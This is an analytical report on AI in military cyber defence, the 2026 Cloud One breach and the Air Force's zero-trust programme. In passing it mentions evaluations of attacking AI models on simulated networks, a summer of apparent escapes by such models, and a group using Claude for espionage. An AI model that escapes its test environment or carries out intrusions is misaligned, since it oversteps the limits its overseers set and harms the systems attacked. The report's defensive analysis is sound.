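Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, makes the clearest argument that AI favours attackers, which Martin reported in September. Automated systems work well when success produces an unmistakable signal, and an attacker's software gets one when it breaks in. Defenders often get no such signal. They also act on live systems, where a bad fix can cause the outage they were trying to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon said some directors would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence.

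The cost of trying again matters as well. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is:

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

One attempt at each of the Air Force's 186 main operating bases would cost about $31,000 at the median price on Zero Energy. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of getting into at least one base would be about 85%. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because bases share software and defences, and a real base has people watching. Still, an attacker who can afford hundreds of attempts doesn't need good odds on any one of them. This is the best reason for the architecture part of Hensley's plan, which assumes that an attacker will get in.

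The same formula also applies to defence, because an intruder who has to complete 32 steps gives the defenders 32 chances to stop the attack. If each step had a 5% chance of raising an alert that somebody acted on in time, they would catch about 81% of attacks. (The real figure would be lower if an intruder who gets past a detection rule once can do so every time.) None of the institute's tests so far has included defenders who respond, so nobody knows how well the models would do against them. The institute plans to add active defences.

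Defenders' best evidence is how fast they are now fixing software. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that major suppliers were repairing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the project behind Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials had seen no matching rise in attackers' use of such flaws. If attackers were finding new flaws before defenders, one would expect such a rise to be the first sign. Horne nevertheless warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months.

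Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The two statements are compatible because the newer attacks all exploited known weaknesses, which AI let attackers do faster and more cheaply. "Marked" doesn't specify the size of the rise, and total attacks may have risen by less, because some of these attackers would probably have struck without AI. These attacks fit the view in the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is likely to change attackers' speed, scale and efficiency much more than their goals.

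On this evidence, AI helps whoever can act on the flaws it finds. A software company that discovers a flaw can fix it in days, and its customers benefit if they install the update promptly. Organisations that update slowly are the most exposed, because attackers can study each published fix to find the flaw it corrects. The Air Force is slow to update plenty of its equipment, including weapon systems designed before the threat existed and pump controllers that operators are afraid to restart. AI will probably help attackers more than defenders of this equipment for years to come.

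Chismon's argument only partly applies to alert triage, which can't break a live system but lacks a clear signal of success even more than most defensive work does. Chismon suggests starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for analysts, and thinks autonomous defence is not ready to be relied on.

Staged attacks by the attacking models could cheaply supply some of the missing signal. At $168 a run, one attack a day on a copy of one of the command's networks would cost about $61,000 a year in computing. Building a realistic copy would cost far more, and after the summer's escapes the command would want to be very sure that the copy wasn't connected to anything else.

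## The Cloud One breach and the move to zero trust

Three months after Hensley presented the plan, Reuters reported that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud computing platform. By 5 December 2026 the Air Force had not confirmed the breach, and nearly everything known about it came from no more than six unnamed people. If they are right, the break-in went unnoticed for months.

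### What Cloud One holds

The Air Force started Cloud One in 2017 as a single place to run its software. It combines the commercial clouds of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and runs scores of applications, including those for pay, personnel records, logistics and maintenance, according to *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times. Applications closer to combat include one that combines air-defence radar and other data from across North America, and another that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations.

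Administrators run a platform like this through its control plane, the software that starts and stops servers, creates accounts and sets permissions. A supply clerk who orders a part uses one application and never touches the control plane. One of Reuters' sources compared the control plane to a universal remote, because someone with access to it could in theory check which aircraft are fit to fly or track spare parts. It is unclear whether the hackers did either.

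### What is known about the breach

Reuters published its report on 27 November. The next day, the Associated Press published an account from another unnamed person, which KSL ran under the title *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system*.

| Question | Answer so far | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| When did the hackers get in? | Early 2026 | One Associated Press source |
| How? | They used a software vulnerability to reach the control plane | One Reuters source |
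| When did the Air Force find out? | In the month or so before 27 November, during an upgrade | Two Reuters sources |
| What did the breach affect? | No classified or "mission critical" systems | One Associated Press source |
| Did the hackers steal data? | Unknown | Reuters could not establish this |
| Who were they? | Unknown | Reuters could not establish this |
| What did the discovery disrupt? | Plans to move more back-office applications to Cloud One, now paused | Three Reuters sources |

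These dates suggest that the break-in was discovered seven to eleven months after it happened. The estimate combines one person's date with two other people's, and nobody has said whether the hackers were active the whole time or left sooner.

Officials have confirmed almost nothing about the breach. The Air Force told Reuters that it does not comment on the security of specific networks and that it takes "prudent measures" to protect them. DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026) reports that it has given other outlets the same statement. The most revealing official remark came from Ryan McArthur, of the Pentagon chief information officer's staff. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) quotes him as saying that officials were "actively working through their issues". McArthur also complained that the reporting was based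 on leaked information. His remarks don't sound like a denial, but they confirm no particular detail.

The unnamed sources disagreed about how serious the breach was. The Associated Press's source called it a minor nuisance and said that the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command had dealt with the threat, though the White House's security councils were still investigating. A Reuters source called it "a big deal", and another said that investigators had brought in US Cyber Command to assess the damage.

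A block on updates left Air Force staff unable to repair applications on Cloud One just as technology companies were disclosing a new batch of serious vulnerabilities. Some users lost their administrator rights, one source told Reuters. These restrictions are weak evidence of how much harm the hackers did, because a careful organisation might take the same steps after finding an intruder who had done very little.

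Although the hackers missed the classified systems, Taylar Rajic of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told DefenseScoop that personnel and logistics data could also be valuable to an adversary. This seems right, since a record of which bases are short of which aircraft parts would be useful in a war even if it were unclassified. It is still unknown whether the hackers took any such record.

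### Whether monitoring or AI played any part

In the only public account of the discovery, people found the intrusion while upgrading the platform, which suggests that monitoring had not already caught it. There are several ways that could have happened, and each would call for a different remedy:

- Nothing recorded the hackers' activity, in which case the Air Force needed more sensors or logs.
- The logs recorded it but no rule raised an alert, in which case it needed better detection rules.
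- An alert went off and somebody dismissed it or never reached it, which is the problem Hensley wanted AI to solve.
- The hackers used the control plane to switch off or alter the logs, in which case it needed copies that Cloud One's administrators couldn't change.

Public information doesn't show which of these happened, if any. Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's chief software officer until 2021, told DefenseScoop that the service "had no way to even track the incident properly" and should detect such intrusions in minutes. Chaillan had set requirements for defending Cloud One, including continuous monitoring and AI, and has since criticised the service for not keeping up with them. He therefore knows the platform's early design well, but he has his own recommendations to defend. The article doesn't explain how he would know what the Air Force could track in 2026, five years after he left.

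More sensors on bases would probably not have helped much. A sensor in the supply office detects only an encrypted connection to a distant data centre, and the hackers may never have gone near a base. The cloud's own record of administrators' commands is usually the best evidence of what somebody does in a control plane. But in that record, a command to create a new account looks much the same whether an administrator or a hacker gave it.

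It is also unclear who was responsible for monitoring Cloud One. Hensley's command provides cybersecurity for the whole department's network, but none of the reports on the breach says whether that duty included Cloud One's control plane. The contractor that runs the platform and the four cloud companies presumably had security duties as well. Responsibility for military networks is generally spread across many organisations. GAO, Congress's audit agency, counted almost 440 Pentagon organisations that conduct cyber operations, including separate cybersecurity service providers.

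It is unclear which contractor was in charge at the time of the break-in. Reuters reported that Leidos took over from SAIC in 2025. A Leidos spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the company took over "in May", under a contract worth $454.9 million. The DefenseScoop article is dated December 2026, which suggests May 2026. If so, SAIC was still in charge in early 2026. SAIC declined to comment, and Leidos referred questions to the Air Force.

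Nobody has reported that the hackers used AI. Chaillan and Rajic both thought the hackers probably hadn't needed it, though neither claimed to have seen evidence from the investigation. The state of AI in early 2026 doesn't settle the question, because no model had yet taken over one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks by itself, but a Chinese group had already used Claude for most of an espionage campaign. Nor has anybody said whether AI was helping to defend Cloud One. The breach is therefore not evidence for or against the tools Hensley requested.

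### How zero trust deals with a stolen password

The traditional way to protect a network is to guard its edge and largely trust whoever is inside. Under zero trust, managers assume that intruders have already got in, so they keep checking users and their devices as they move around the network (DefenseScoop, 2024). The Department of the Air Force's strategy, *DAF Zero Trust*, treats every connection as coming from an untrusted source and warns that zero trust is not an off-the-shelf product.

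Suppose a thief steals the password of a clerk in the base supply office and wants aircraft maintenance records.

The first obstacle is the identity check, which requires a second proof, such as the clerk's smart card, and stops a thief abroad who has only the password. But some legitimate users have no card. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon's security-clearance agency handles about 1.4 million separate logons, including those of retirees and family members who can't use one. These users need another way to log on, and a thief is likely to look for the weakest method.

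If the thief tricks the clerk into approving the login, the system next checks whether the computer is Air Force-issued and has the latest security updates. The thief's own laptop fails this check, so the thief sends the clerk an infected email attachment and takes over the office computer instead.

Both checks now pass, but the clerk's account still has limited permissions. It can open the supply orders for one base because the job requires it, but it can't open the maintenance database.

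The thief could try to bypass the login by attacking a flaw in the maintenance server. Microsegmentation helps prevent this by dividing the network into small zones, each with a list of permitted connections. A firewall or similar checkpoint blocks everything else. The supply office's list might include the supply server and email but not the maintenance server, so the checkpoint would block the attack.

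The number of possible connections shows how much difference the zones make. On an open network of *n* computers, the number of pairs that can connect directly is:

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

For 2,000 computers, that is about two million pairs. If engineers divide them into 100 closed zones of 20, only 19,000 pairs remain, and a thief on the clerk's computer can directly reach 19 others instead of 1,999. A real base has to allow some connections between zones, and a server that every zone can use, such as the email server, becomes an obvious next target.

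The checks continue after login. If the clerk's account starts copying thousands of orders at three in the morning, the system can require the card again or end the session. Without these checks, the thief could quietly take everything the clerk is allowed to see.

Zero trust still needs monitoring and a good way to sort alerts. An attempt to connect from the supply office to the maintenance server is a better sign of an intrusion than a large file transfer, because it has fewer innocent explanations. But if engineers forget to list a connection that people need, the checkpoint will keep blocking legitimate work and adding false alerts.

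The Cloud One case, if Reuters' source is right about the control plane, points to a more serious weakness. The checks multiply an intruder's difficulties only if one flaw can't defeat them all. Let *q*₁ to *q*₄ be the chances of passing each of four independent checks, and *c* the chance of taking over the software that controls all four. The intruder's overall chance of success is:

$$P = c + (1-c)\,q_1 q_2 q_3 q_4$$

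If the thief has a one-in-five chance at each check and no way to take over the controls, *P* is 0.16%. A 1% chance of taking over the controls raises *P* to about 1.2%, seven times as high. Making the four checks stricter would help very little, and the money would be better spent protecting the controls, for example by requiring a second administrator to approve any change in permissions.

Air Force Materiel Command described Cloud One in September 2024 as "pre-enabled" for zero-trust compliance, and Bernstein reports that the platform has a zero trust architecture. John Kindervag, who devised the zero trust model, told Bernstein that when a system described as zero trust fails, there has been "a policy failure in some part of the process". Kindervag was not speaking about Cloud One in particular, and he works for Illumio, which sells microsegmentation software. His remark is a good reason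 to look for a permission that was too generous, but it is a weak defence of the model because it could be used to explain away any breach.

### The 2027 deadline and the Air Force's progress

A 2022 Pentagon strategy requires the department's organisations to reach the "target level" of zero trust by 30 September 2027, the end of fiscal 2027. To do so, they must complete 91 activities. The first on the Department of Defense's official list, *DoD Zero Trust Activities*, is an inventory of users that identifies those with special privileges, because an organisation must know who its administrators are before it can limit their permissions.

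Officials said in May 2024 that they were on track, DefenseScoop reported. An audit by the DoD Inspector General (2025) found that the Pentagon had produced the zero trust strategy and design that Congress required, but had not finished the policies the same law required for operational technology and weapon systems.

U.S. Air Force's *DAF ZT FMO hosts Zero Trust Milestone Champion Jamboree Event* describes the service's own roadmap of 48 milestones and includes the 16th Air Force among the organisations that track and manage the work. The best public account of progress is Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive*, which covers an eight-hour review in April 2025. Microsegmentation was among the priorities. The review found slow decision-making, gaps in funding and "undefined criteria for completion". The last is the most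 worrying, because a claim to be on track means little if nobody has decided what counts as done. The service promised to set clear criteria but doesn't appear to have published a completion figure since.

It also plans to go beyond the target level to "intermediate maturity" by the end of fiscal 2028, DefenseScoop reported. That looks ambitious, because some basic parts are still missing. In November 2026, less than eleven months before the target-level deadline, the Defense Information Systems Agency was seeking a company to build a prototype identity system for the whole Pentagon, which it called "the critical first layer" of its zero trust design, according to Mitchell (2026), in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*. The services, including the Air Force, do have their own identity systems.

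Civilian agencies have also struggled to carry out their zero trust plans. FedScoop's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (2026) reported that 20 of 22 agencies had complete plans, but only five had followed all the federal guidance on putting them into effect. The agencies blamed shortages of staff and money, among other things.

Operational technology will take longer. Slides by Resnick (2025), from the Pentagon's zero trust office, give fiscal 2030 as a provisional date for bringing it to the target level. One difficulty is that these systems are usually not connected, "so you can't see them every day", as an Air Force official said in the Association of Defense Communities' *Air Force Moving Forward with Zero Trust Cyber Policy from Pentagon* (2025). A controller that runs a fuel pump may also be too old to check identities, so engineers would have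 to put the identity check in front of it. In its April 2025 account, the Air Force says its first pilot projects on such equipment succeeded but gives no details.

Zero trust would still require work after the deadline was met. Kindervag told Bernstein that many people treat it as a checklist when it is a strategy, and other experts at the same event called it a moving target. Somebody has to revise the permitted connections whenever a squadron arrives, a clerk changes jobs or an office installs new software. Each revision could leave a gap, so a network that passed all 91 activities in September could have a serious one by October.

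Lt. Gen. Stanton, who heads both the Defense Information Systems Agency and the Cyber Defense Command, wants AI agents to take part in defence and wants software to make such changes automatically. But he warned in November that the Pentagon's networks were too complicated to automate safely, because one change could have unforeseen effects elsewhere, Harper reported. He also said that expecting a headquarters to run a zero trust network without proper training was "a dream".
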